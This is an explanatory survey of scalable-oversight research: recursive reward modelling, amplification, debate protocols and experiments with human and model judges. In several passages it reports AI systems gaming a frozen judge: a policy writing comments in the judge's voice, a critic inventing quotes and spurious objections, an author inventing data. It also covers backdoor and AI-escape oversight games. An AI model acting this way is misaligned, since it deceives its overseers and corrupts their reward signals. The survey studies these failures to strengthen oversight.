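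Asking unaided people to judge such plans after each round of training reduces reward model error, which is a good reason not to rely on old comparisons alone. It doesn't reduce labeller error, because the new judges can't see any more than the old ones. Debate and recursive reward modelling are meant to reduce labeller error. In debate, AI systems argue in front of a judge, and in recursive reward modelling, AI assistants help people evaluate.

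## Proposals for helping people judge work beyond their ability

A labeller who can't tell a good plan from a bad one might be able to with the right help. Researchers call methods of providing that help scalable oversight. These methods aim to reduce labeller error by changing how a person reaches a judgement, while leaving the rest of RLHF the same.

### Recursive reward modelling

One way to help is to use each trained AI as an assistant for evaluating the next, as Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. One of their examples is an AI that runs experiments and writes a research paper. It could get a training label like this:

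1. People compare short reviews of papers. A reward model learns from their choices, and a reviewing assistant trains against it.
2. A more capable AI, the author, writes two papers on the same question. Nobody has ever compared papers like these.
3. The assistant reviews both. It checks the experiments, whether the results support the conclusions, and whether the findings are new. Suppose it finds that one paper tested its method on the same data used to develop it.
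4. The person reads the reviews, confirms the complaint and prefers the other paper. The author's reward model trains on that choice.
5. The trained author can then help people evaluate something harder, such as a whole research programme.

This works only if evaluating an output is easier than producing it, which Leike and colleagues think is true of many tasks. Finding a route that visits every town on a map exactly once can take a computer a very long time, but anyone can check a proposed route. The assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, where judging the answer means working it out. Leike and colleagues suggest also asking for an explanation, since that is usually easier to check. But such explanations misled the readers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

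The assistants also have to check everything that matters about the work. If none of them checks whether the data are real, the author can raise its score by inventing data. Leike and colleagues suggest that one AI could propose a list of checks and another could look for anything missing from it.

These proposals leave open whether errors build up when each AI serves as the assistant for the next. Suppose each AI has an error rate of 1% from its own mistakes and also picks up half of its assistant's error rate. The total stays below 2%, however many AIs there are. If each AI instead picks up 1.2 times its assistant's error rate, because it learns to exploit whatever the assistant misses, the total reaches 26% by the tenth AI. Using several assistants, or training some to look for the others' mistakes, might keep that factor below one.

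### Iterated amplification

A hard question can also be split into easier ones. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system. People may judge the designs badly, and waiting to see how such systems turn out would take about ten years.

To choose between transport designs, a person asks an AI smaller questions, such as how well each design would serve different groups of passengers, what it would cost and what could go wrong. Separate copies of the AI answer these questions, and the person weighs the answers and picks a design. This choice involves value judgements, such as how much disruption during construction is acceptable. Training then teaches the AI to give the same final answer directly, without the smaller questions. That final answer is the training label,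 and the person and a single copy of the AI might not have reached it on their own.

The improved AI gives better answers to small questions, so a person working with it can take on harder ones. The method works only if a person with several copies of the AI does better than one copy alone, but a slight advantage is enough.

Christiano and colleagues tested this on five puzzles. One was to predict where an object ends up after many repetitions of the same shuffle of 64 objects. To find its position after 16 shuffles, one can ask where it is after 8, and then where an object starting from there would be after another 8. The AI learned to predict two or three shuffles first and worked up to longer sequences. A hand-written program split the questions in place of a person, so the tests don't show whether people can split up real questions. They do suggest that an AI can learn splitting from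 relatively few examples, since each puzzle took between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program, while training directly on correct answers took tens of millions of examples.

### Debate

In amplification, a person has to think of the question that would expose a flaw, whereas in debate an opposing AI has that job. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AIs to play a zero-sum game in which they argue in front of a person, who decides which of them said the most true and useful things.

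*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate about a large change to a program might go. One AI writes the change and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The writer goes through the function step by step and argues that the value is right. The reviewer then disputes a single step, which relies on a library (code written by someone else), and the writer cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use, so the judge only has to look up the version number.

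If the reviewer is right, it wins and the author loses, and training adjusts both. The author gets a label for code that is unlike anything in an old dataset, even though nobody has read most of it.

The judge doesn't assign sides, so neither debater has to lie, and both may give the same answer. Irving and colleagues' proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. It also requires debaters of equal ability, which a developer can arrange by having one model play both sides.

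### How much a short debate can settle

A debate can be far shorter than the full argument because it follows only the disputed part. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims that there are 7 prime numbers up to 16, when there are 6. She has to split her count between the two halves of the range, so she claims 4 up to 8 and 3 from 9 to 16. Her opponent, Bob, disputes the upper half, so she splits that, and they continue until she is claiming that 15 is prime. The judge only has to add small numbers and check whether 15 is prime. This takes four splits for 16 numbers and only 20 for a million.

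Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this. Call an amount polynomial if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. With a debate, a judge who can do only a polynomial amount of computation can settle any problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the solution takes exponentially many steps. Without a debate, the same judge could check only answers that come with a short proof. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the amount of the debate the judge needs to inspect grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

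The 2018 theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, and that the judge is right about the final claim. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and don't expect real AIs to solve every such problem. The assumption of unlimited computing power is the most troubling, because Bob has to know which half of the range contains the lie, and finding out may take far more work than it took Alice to tell it.

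*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed this condition by having Alice write out her whole argument. Bob points to a step he thinks is wrong, and people judge only that step. If Alice has drafted a contract, they read the same small number of sentences however long the contract is. An honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, and wins even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power.

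The protocol also allows for disagreement among people. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on caffeine and learning. She leaves out one study as clearly flawed and estimates that 75% of people would agree. If Bob objects, human raters vote on the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

For this version, the conclusion must not depend too heavily on small shifts in people's judgements. Let $K$ be the largest ratio between a shift in the conclusion's probability and the shift in judgements that causes it. The number of votes needed grows with $K^2$ but not with the length of the argument. Even at $K = 1$, the published protocol requires about 20 million votes on the disputed step. Researchers rarely optimise the constants in proofs like this, so a practical version could probably use far fewer.

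The need for a complete written argument is harder to avoid. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI may reach its conclusion by a short computation that people can't follow, and that a version they could check may be far too long to produce. Debaters would then have to go back to splitting claims.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

When a debater splits a false claim into smaller ones, the opponent may be unable to find which of them is false. Suppose Alice, debating Bob, claims that a certain 617-digit number is prime. A fast test shows both of them that it isn't, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. Alice splits her claim in two, arguing that the number has no prime factor below some value and none above it. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but he can't say which without factoring the number. *Debate update* (Barnes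 and Christiano, 2020) gave this example and named the difficulty the obfuscated-arguments problem.

They doubt this trick would work, because a judge could probably be persuaded that Alice's argument is evasive. They are more worried by what happened in debates between people about physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument out of reasonable-sounding claims, choosing ones that had about an even chance of being true if the answer was wrong. The argument contained a mistake, but the honest debater couldn't find it.

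Suppose such an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong. Checking one step at random would find the mistake 0.1% of the time. If the argument were sound, a dishonest opponent could still claim that it contained a mistake, and a random check would find nothing. To tell these situations apart, the judge would have to check most of the steps, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary. Iterated amplification has the same weakness, because a person may split a question into parts that the AI can't answer correctly.

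### Protocols for stable arguments

In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, Alice splits her claim as before, but Bob gives each part a probability of being true instead of having to find the mistake. Alice chooses a part where she thinks his probability is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. She earns points only if she is right about the direction. If she divides the possible factors of the 617-digit number into ten ranges, Bob can give each range a 10% chance of containing the smaller factor. Alice doesn't know which range contains it either, so she can gain very little by disputing his probabilities.

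Honest arguments become harder to defend, because Bob can cast a little doubt on every part. To withstand this, a correct argument has to be stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each part has a probability of at most $\epsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most $\rho\epsilon$ of being wrong. The 1,000-step argument does badly, with a $\rho$ of 1,000, because each step has only a 0.1% chance of being the wrong one but the conclusion is certain to be wrong.

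Now suppose that people would accept a claim if most of the 99 published papers on it were sound and supported it, and that 66 do. Overturning the claim would require finding fault with 17 of the 66. The claim would be certain to fail only if each of the 66 had about a 26% chance of being wrong, so $\rho$ is about 4.

An honest Alice wins if she knows the answer to every part and can find a stable way to split the question. If no stable split exists, the protocol rejects her argument even when it is correct. A dishonest Alice loses, but the proof guarantees this only on average over many questions. Bob's strategy in the proof also needs computation that grows exponentially with the number of parts in each split, so each split must have few parts. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the original definition of stability.

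*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive to mistakes, and she loses if he is right. Otherwise he picks a part at random, with more weight on the parts that matter most, and she has to defend it. If Alice says that 66 of the 99 papers support a false claim, at least 17 of those 66 don't, so Bob has a 26% chance of picking one. If she says that 50 do, a single false entry could decide the result and Bob might have only a 2% chance of finding it, so he would instead object that the argument is too sensitive.

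Bob has to know how the conclusion depends on its parts, but not which parts are false. The debate splits each part that Bob picks until it reaches a claim simple enough for a person to judge. With five levels of splitting and $\rho = 4$, one debate catches a lie with probability at least $1/4^5$, or one in 1,024. About 3,070 repetitions would catch it with 95% probability, and each needs at most one human judgement. If every claim splits into 99 parts, checking everything at the bottom would take 9.5 billion human judgements.

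The new guarantee holds for every question, not only on average, and following the protocol honestly is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, Bob may need a different winning strategy for each strategy Alice might use. Li and colleagues also prove that the new protocol uses close to the minimum number of queries about what people would judge. With $d$ levels of splitting, any protocol of this kind needs on the order of $\rho^d$ such queries, counting Bob's as well as the judge's. The proof treats human judgement as a black box, which one can learn about only by asking.

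A chain of reasoning that fails if any link fails therefore takes about as much work to verify by debate as by checking every link. This is a serious limit if Barnes and Christiano are right that many important decisions don't have arguments short or robust enough to verify. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols in which a single AI, without an opponent, proves the result of a computation that relies on human judgement.

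### Whether debaters would learn to be honest

The theorems show that a winning strategy exists, but training still has to find it. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes worst-case complexity the wrong starting point. They doubt that even a superhuman AI would solve the hardest cases of problems like those in PSPACE. Its advantage would more likely come from having learned things about the world that people haven't. A theory of oversight should therefore examine what debaters learn from a judge's verdicts.

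In Lechner and colleagues' model, the debaters don't know the judge's standard and see only the verdict after each debate. Opposing debaters don't always learn well from these verdicts. In one case the paper constructs, they can give wrong answers half the time, while a pair that cooperates to learn the standard is wrong at most once. The failing debaters use strategies chosen only for the worst case, so ordinary training might avoid this failure. But Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 about a related problem, that two debaters that have both become honest may forget how to expose lies, and then one of them can start winning by lying again.

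The results on mistaken verdicts are more worrying. Suppose that with a perfect judge, cooperating debaters would make at most $m$ mistakes before learning the task. If the judge gives $k$ wrong verdicts, they can make on the order of $m \times k$ mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after each answer, the error rate can eventually fall to about the rate of wrong labels, but in debate it may stay several times higher.

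These results show that good rules aren't enough, but they don't refute the earlier theorems, which establish when a verdict deserves trust if the debaters play well. Lechner and colleagues also keep part of the worst-case approach, since their bounds assume that an adversary chooses the questions and the wrong verdicts. How much a judge's errors multiply in real training remains unknown.

### Training the judge on old comparisons

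All three proposals still need human data. Recursive reward modelling needs people to judge the assistants' work as well as the final output. Amplification needs examples of people splitting questions and weighing the answers, and debate needs human verdicts. People couldn't do this for every training example, so each proposal also uses a network that learns to imitate them. A developer could try to train that network once, on a fixed dataset.

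Christiano and colleagues say that in amplification the network has to be updated throughout training, because its inputs include the AI's answers to the smaller questions, which keep changing as the AI learns. Leike and colleagues also want people to keep giving feedback during training, citing the Atari agents that learned to exploit frozen reward models. They add that it may be better to train all the assistants together, so that each learns on the kind of work it will have to check.

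The case for a fixed dataset is stronger with debate. If judging debates is easier than taking part in them, a model that predicts human verdicts can be less capable than the debaters and learn from less data. Irving and colleagues therefore expected such a model to judge most debates. The claims at the end of a debate may also change less than the work being debated. For example, old verdicts on claims about library versions could help settle a debate about new code.

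Irving and colleagues tested a frozen judge on images of handwritten digits. They trained it in advance to recognise a digit from six random pixels, which it did 59% of the time. When two debaters chose the pixels, the honest one won 89% of the time. However, the judge had learned from correct labels, not from people's verdicts.

Debaters could exploit a frozen judge's errors because they influence which claims reach it. Suppose the judge is wrong about one simple claim in 1,000. This would hardly matter if claims reached it at random. But if a dishonest debater has 1,000 different ways to argue, each ending in a different claim, there is a 63% chance that the judge is wrong about at least one of those claims. Training would favour the argument that leads to it, and the opponent might have no chance to reply because the debate ends at that claim.

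People judging the current debates could correct such mistakes if they judge the claim correctly themselves. In their work on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that people make the final judgement during training, and they leave open what happens if a flawed reward model judges instead. Irving and colleagues suggest showing the same debates to people and to the predictor to see how closely they agree. Even a developer with a very large fixed dataset would need some new human verdicts to make this comparison.

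Irving and colleagues also worry about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. A debater could learn to steer toward claims that people wrongly believe, much as the human simulator learns to report what people would conclude. The theorems rule this out by assuming that people judge the final claims correctly. This is much weaker than assuming that people can judge a superintelligent system's whole plan, but only experiments with people can show how often it holds.

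## Experiments on assisted judgement

To find out how well people judge with an AI's help, researchers need questions whose answers they know and the judges don't. In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed such an experiment, called sandwiching, in which the AI's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts work with the AI on a task they can't do well alone, without any help from the experts, who then mark the results. The non-experts are in much the same position as everyone would be with a superintelligent system, so researchers can measure whether a kind of help works before AI systems exceed everyone.

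Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simple version in which people chatted with an assistant that often made mistakes. Existing answer keys replaced the experts. On exam questions from many subjects, people got 57% right alone and 75% with the assistant, which got at most 66% by itself. On questions about long stories, with five minutes for each, people went from 49% to 77%, and the assistant alone reached 67%. Published estimates of expert accuracy are about 90% for the exam questions and 94% for the story questions. Participants sometimes accepted false claims that sounded plausible. Of their pooled exam answers with the highest possible confidence, only 81% were right.

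### One adviser or two opponents

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested what happens when an adviser may be lying. They introduced consultancy, in which a single expert is assigned one of two answers to defend, the wrong one half the time, and the judge asks questions. They meant this as a worst case of RLHF, where people also judge a single system that may have learned only to sound truthful. They compared it with debate, in which two experts defend opposite answers.

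The questions were about science fiction stories that the experts could read and the judges couldn't. Judges saw only the arguments and short quotes, which the software marked as genuine. The experts were people too, many of them from New York University's debate team. Judges chose correctly 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, a barely statistically significant difference. Consultants defending a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a mistake, the judge never got the dishonest consultant to reveal the key evidence, which an opponent in a debate could have quoted.

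When GPT-4 took the experts' place, judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies. One reason debate had no advantage was that GPT-4 was unconvincing when it defended wrong answers. Judges still reached the right answer in 87% of the consultancies where it did this, so an opponent could add little.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found a clear advantage for debate with AI debaters. They used GPT-4-Turbo, sampled 16 versions of each argument, and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. The questions again came from stories that the judges couldn't read. These are the shares of questions that judges answered correctly:

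| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The researchers also varied how persuasive the models were. Judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters did, because the debater with the right answer gained more than its opponent. This is encouraging because training a model to win the judge's approval would make it more persuasive.

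Khan and colleagues selected persuasive arguments but didn't train the debaters by self-play. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained models to win debates on story questions, which also made judges more accurate. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the strongest alternative to debate in that work was double consultancy, where the judge reads a separate case for each answer. Some of debate's advantage may therefore come from the judge hearing both sides, rather than from the debaters' replies to each other.

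### When the judge can see everything

The debaters in these experiments could help the judge just by finding the right quote. A superintelligent system's judges might have all the relevant documents and still not understand them. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues therefore added tasks in which the judge had the same information as the debaters but less ability (*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, 2024). They tested nine tasks of 128 questions each, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Gemini Pro 1.5 debated, and four language models of equal or lower ability judged.

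Debate beat consultancy on every task. But consultancy is a weak baseline, because the consultant defends a wrong answer half the time and a judge might do better by ignoring the consultant. Debate also beat having the judge answer alone when the judge could not see the source text, but it helped only slightly or not at all when nothing was hidden. Judges who could read the source text did at least as well without a debate.

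Kenton and colleagues also tried open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend. The judge was equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen correctly or not. Training on such verdicts would reinforce whichever answers the consultant already tended to choose. When an opponent argued against the chosen answer, the judge caught many more of the wrong choices but also rejected slightly more of the correct ones.

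### Debate as a source of reward labels

In training, a judge usually has to decide whether the policy's answer is good, not choose between two answers supplied by researchers. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether debate makes such verdicts more accurate. A strong model, the proposer, solves a problem and argues for its solution. A critic, which is the same model with a different prompt, says whether it agrees and why. After two rounds of argument, a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The main baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer argues for its solution without a critic.

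The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. If 70% of solutions were correct, a judge that approved everything would be right 70% of the time but score only 41 out of 100. The table shows how many points debate added over open consultancy and how often each model solved the problems alone.

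| Task | Debater (solved alone) | Judge (solved alone) | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 14.0 |
| Programs | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | 1.4 |
| Programs | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 15.7 |

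The two small differences could easily be chance. The gain for the largest Qwen pair depended partly on the wording of the judge's instructions and fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 points. This matters for training because approving a wrong solution rewards the policy for bad work.

Elasky and colleagues explain the split by arguing that debate helps only when the critic is better than the unaided judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge checks the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. In the three pairs where debate helped, judges checked the work in at least 90% of the correct post-debate verdicts that the team reviewed. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of the verdicts without a critic but in only 16% to 31% with one, so the critic seems to have made this judge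 check the work less often.

These conditions are a plausible explanation, but five pairs are too few to establish them as a rule. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an online post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal updated in June 2026, added a test on mathematics and gave a simpler condition, which is that the judge must be above some minimum level of capability. That minimum can't just be the ability to solve the problem, since Gemini 3 Flash solved only one puzzle in eight on its own and still benefited.

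Nearly all the gain came from the critic's first statement. Leaving out the later rebuttals changed at most 6% of the verdicts in the pairs where debate helped. A developer who only wants a label could therefore ask for one independent critique and skip the rest. Replacing the critic with a second consultant did not close the gap on the programming problems, so extra computing power alone doesn't explain the benefit.

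In those three pairs, the judge's final score was within 3 points of the critic's own, so the judge gained about as much as it could from the critic. But nobody had trained these critics to persuade the judge. Such training would give a critic a reason to attack correct solutions too.

### Training against a frozen judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), trained the critic and the policy together. The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen. The training used mathematics problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results, not in the debate training.

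Training worked in three ways:

- In the baseline, the judge read a solution and voted eight times on whether its final answer was correct. The policy's reward was the share of votes in favour.
- In debate, a critic wrote a short objection before the vote and earned the share of votes against the solution. The same network learned both roles.
- In a third version, a program checked the final answer, which showed roughly how well the policy could do with perfect labels.

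The baseline showed overoptimization, with accuracy peaking and then falling while the judge's verdicts became less and less reliable. The policy learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or of an imaginary critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

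With debate, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. The highest accuracy on new problems was 72.6% for the baseline, 74.7% for debate and 77.3% with the answer checker. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between the baseline and perfect labels:

$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 0.45$$

The two-point gain is small. The stability is more useful because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

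Some of the stability may come from slower training. For debate, the team cut the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the network, to a quarter of its usual value, and only about half of each batch trained the policy to solve problems. The team also did only three baseline runs and four debate runs. The judge was a general language model that read each solution, so the experiment doesn't show that debate would protect a reward model trained on old comparisons.

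In preliminary tests from the same experiments, a frozen critic did no better than the baseline, so the critic apparently had to keep learning as the policy changed. The team also asked the judge to pick the better of two solutions, as labellers do in RLHF. The policy learned to exploit these comparisons faster than verdicts on single solutions, because the judge often chose for reasons other than correctness.

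Tricks that fool the judge also spread easily to new problems. When the policy trained on an answer checker, its reward was much higher on training problems than on new ones, but with the AI judge, that gap was much smaller. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this is because the same trick can work on almost any problem, while mathematical skill is more specific. If so, a developer can't expect more varied prompts to remove a weakness that the judge shows on all of them.

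The critic needed restraints as well. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Even with a limit, the critic learned to quibble over the wording of problems, and late in training it rarely admitted that a solution was right, despite instructions to do so. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restraints, debate training will usually end with the players exploiting the judge.

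They then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. The baseline failed faster. One critique helped, and a rebuttal from the policy helped further, bringing accuracy almost to the level the ordinary judge reached with one critique. Rebuttals had made no difference with the ordinary judge, which agrees with Elasky and colleagues' finding, so a weak judge seems to need more of the argument. But the critic also invented quotes from the solution, and the policy responded with accusations and capital letters, so accurate final answers didn't require an honest debate.

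A further test suggests that the judge was the bottleneck, because a critic could recognise a wrong solution and still fail to convince the judge. The researchers trained the critic on correct labels, and it learned to recognise wrong solutions reasonably well. But it made only slow progress when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth.

Other attempts to train debaters had less success. Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent experiment in which the policy got better at mathematics while the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models on prover-estimator debate, the protocol designed to handle arguments whose flaw nobody can find. They report misaligned incentives even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

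### Learning more than the supervisor knows

Another approach leaves the judge unaided and relies on the stronger model to generalize correctly from imperfect labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) by training strong models on labels from weaker ones. The strong student can outperform its weak supervisor if it already has the relevant knowledge and mainly needs the labels to identify the task. As above, they measured success by the share of the performance gap between the supervisor and a strong model trained on correct labels that the student closed.

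On standard language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2 recovered about half of the gap. An extra training term that encouraged the student to keep its own confident answers raised this to nearly 80%. Results were worst on reward modelling, the task that matters most for replacing human comparisons. There the student had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, and ordinary training recovered only about 10% of the gap.

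Recent work suggests that weak-to-strong learning is possible but unreliable. In 2026, Le and colleagues trained reward models that sometimes beat their weak teachers on familiar data but lost much of their accuracy on other datasets. Researchers have also tried to improve the teacher first. Kenton and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Lang, Huang and Li in which strong models debate and the weak teacher trains on what they write. This makes the teacher better informed but also gives the stronger models a way to influence it.

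Burns and colleagues warned that their test may be easier than the real problem in one respect, because a small language model's mistakes may be harder to imitate or easier to ignore than human mistakes. A superhuman student might predict human mistakes very well and learn to repeat them, as the human simulator does in the diamond example.

### What happens as the gap grows

Whether any of these methods would work for superintelligence depends on how well they work as the capability gap between the overseen system and its overseer grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models of different strengths play four games, each with an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it. In debate, the overseer was the judge, and a debater won by convincing it of a wrong answer. The other games involved finding a hidden traitor among the players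 (Mafia), finding a backdoor planted in a program, and stopping an AI's escape in a simulated company.

The researchers measured general ability by Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, where a gap of 400 points means that users would prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time. They then fitted lines relating this rating to skill in each game, and estimated how well nested oversight would work. In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker for the next. Every step has to succeed, so a chain of five steps, each with a 90% chance of success, would work only 59% of the time.

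Even with the best number of steps, the estimated success rates at a 400-point gap were low:

| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Finding backdoors | 10.0% |
| Preventing escape | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest estimated success rate, but it is barely better than guessing, since a judge who picked answers at random would be right 50% of the time. In the other games, random play would almost never succeed. The estimated rates fall further as the overseen system gets stronger.

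A more hopeful finding was that, on most question sets, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters were no better at winning with wrong answers. If that continued, improving the judge would be worthwhile. However, the debates used only 20 questions from each dataset, and the researchers told the models to act as opponents instead of training them to. The models' ratings also ranged over only 274 points, so the estimates at 400 points extend the fitted lines well beyond the data.

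### How the tests compare

The experiments differ in who judged, what the judge lacked and whether anyone trained a model on the verdicts.

| Study | Judge | What the judge lacked | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | People | Specialist knowledge or reading time | People's answers |
| Michael and colleagues | People | The story | Verdicts |
| Khan and colleagues | People and models | The story | Verdicts |
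| Burns and colleagues | Models | General ability | Trained model |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Models | The source text or ability | Verdicts |
| Engels and colleagues | Models | General ability | Verdicts and game results |
| Elasky and colleagues | Models | Some skill at code or puzzles | Verdicts |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Model | Some skill at mathematics | Trained policy and verdicts |

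None of these studies compared a fixed judge with one that researchers kept retraining. In the experiments by Bowman, Michael and their colleagues, participants saw the correct answer after each question and could learn from it. Nobody could give them those answers if they were judging a superintelligent system. Kenton and colleagues suggest in their 2026 paper that debate will scale better than updating the reward model during training, but they didn't test the two against each other, and their method doesn't rule out using both.

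None of these experiments involved training a policy on debates that people judged. It is therefore still unclear whether people can reliably judge the small claims a debate ends with, as the debate theorems assume. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which each person saw only one step of an argument. People caught some invalid arguments, but their judgements of single steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. Errors add up even when each check is easy. If a person gets each check right 98% of the time, and one failed check is enough to reject a claim, a true claim that needs 20 checks could be rejected about a third of the time.

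The gaps in ability were also small compared with the gap between people and a superintelligent system. In the 2026 training experiment, the judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself, and the policy it supervised peaked at 75%. Claude Opus 4.5 judged its immediate successor. The story experiments had a wide gap in information, but a judge could have closed it by reading the story for an hour. The gap in ability between GPT-2 and GPT-4 is much larger, but people could already judge the tasks that Burns and colleagues gave the models.

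Sandwiching also gets harder as AI improves, because it needs someone who knows the right answer. Once a system outperforms the best experts in a field, researchers can still test oversight on problems with checkable answers, or plant known errors in the system's work and see whether judges find them. But they would have no experts who could grade the system's judgements on questions such as whether a research plan is sound.
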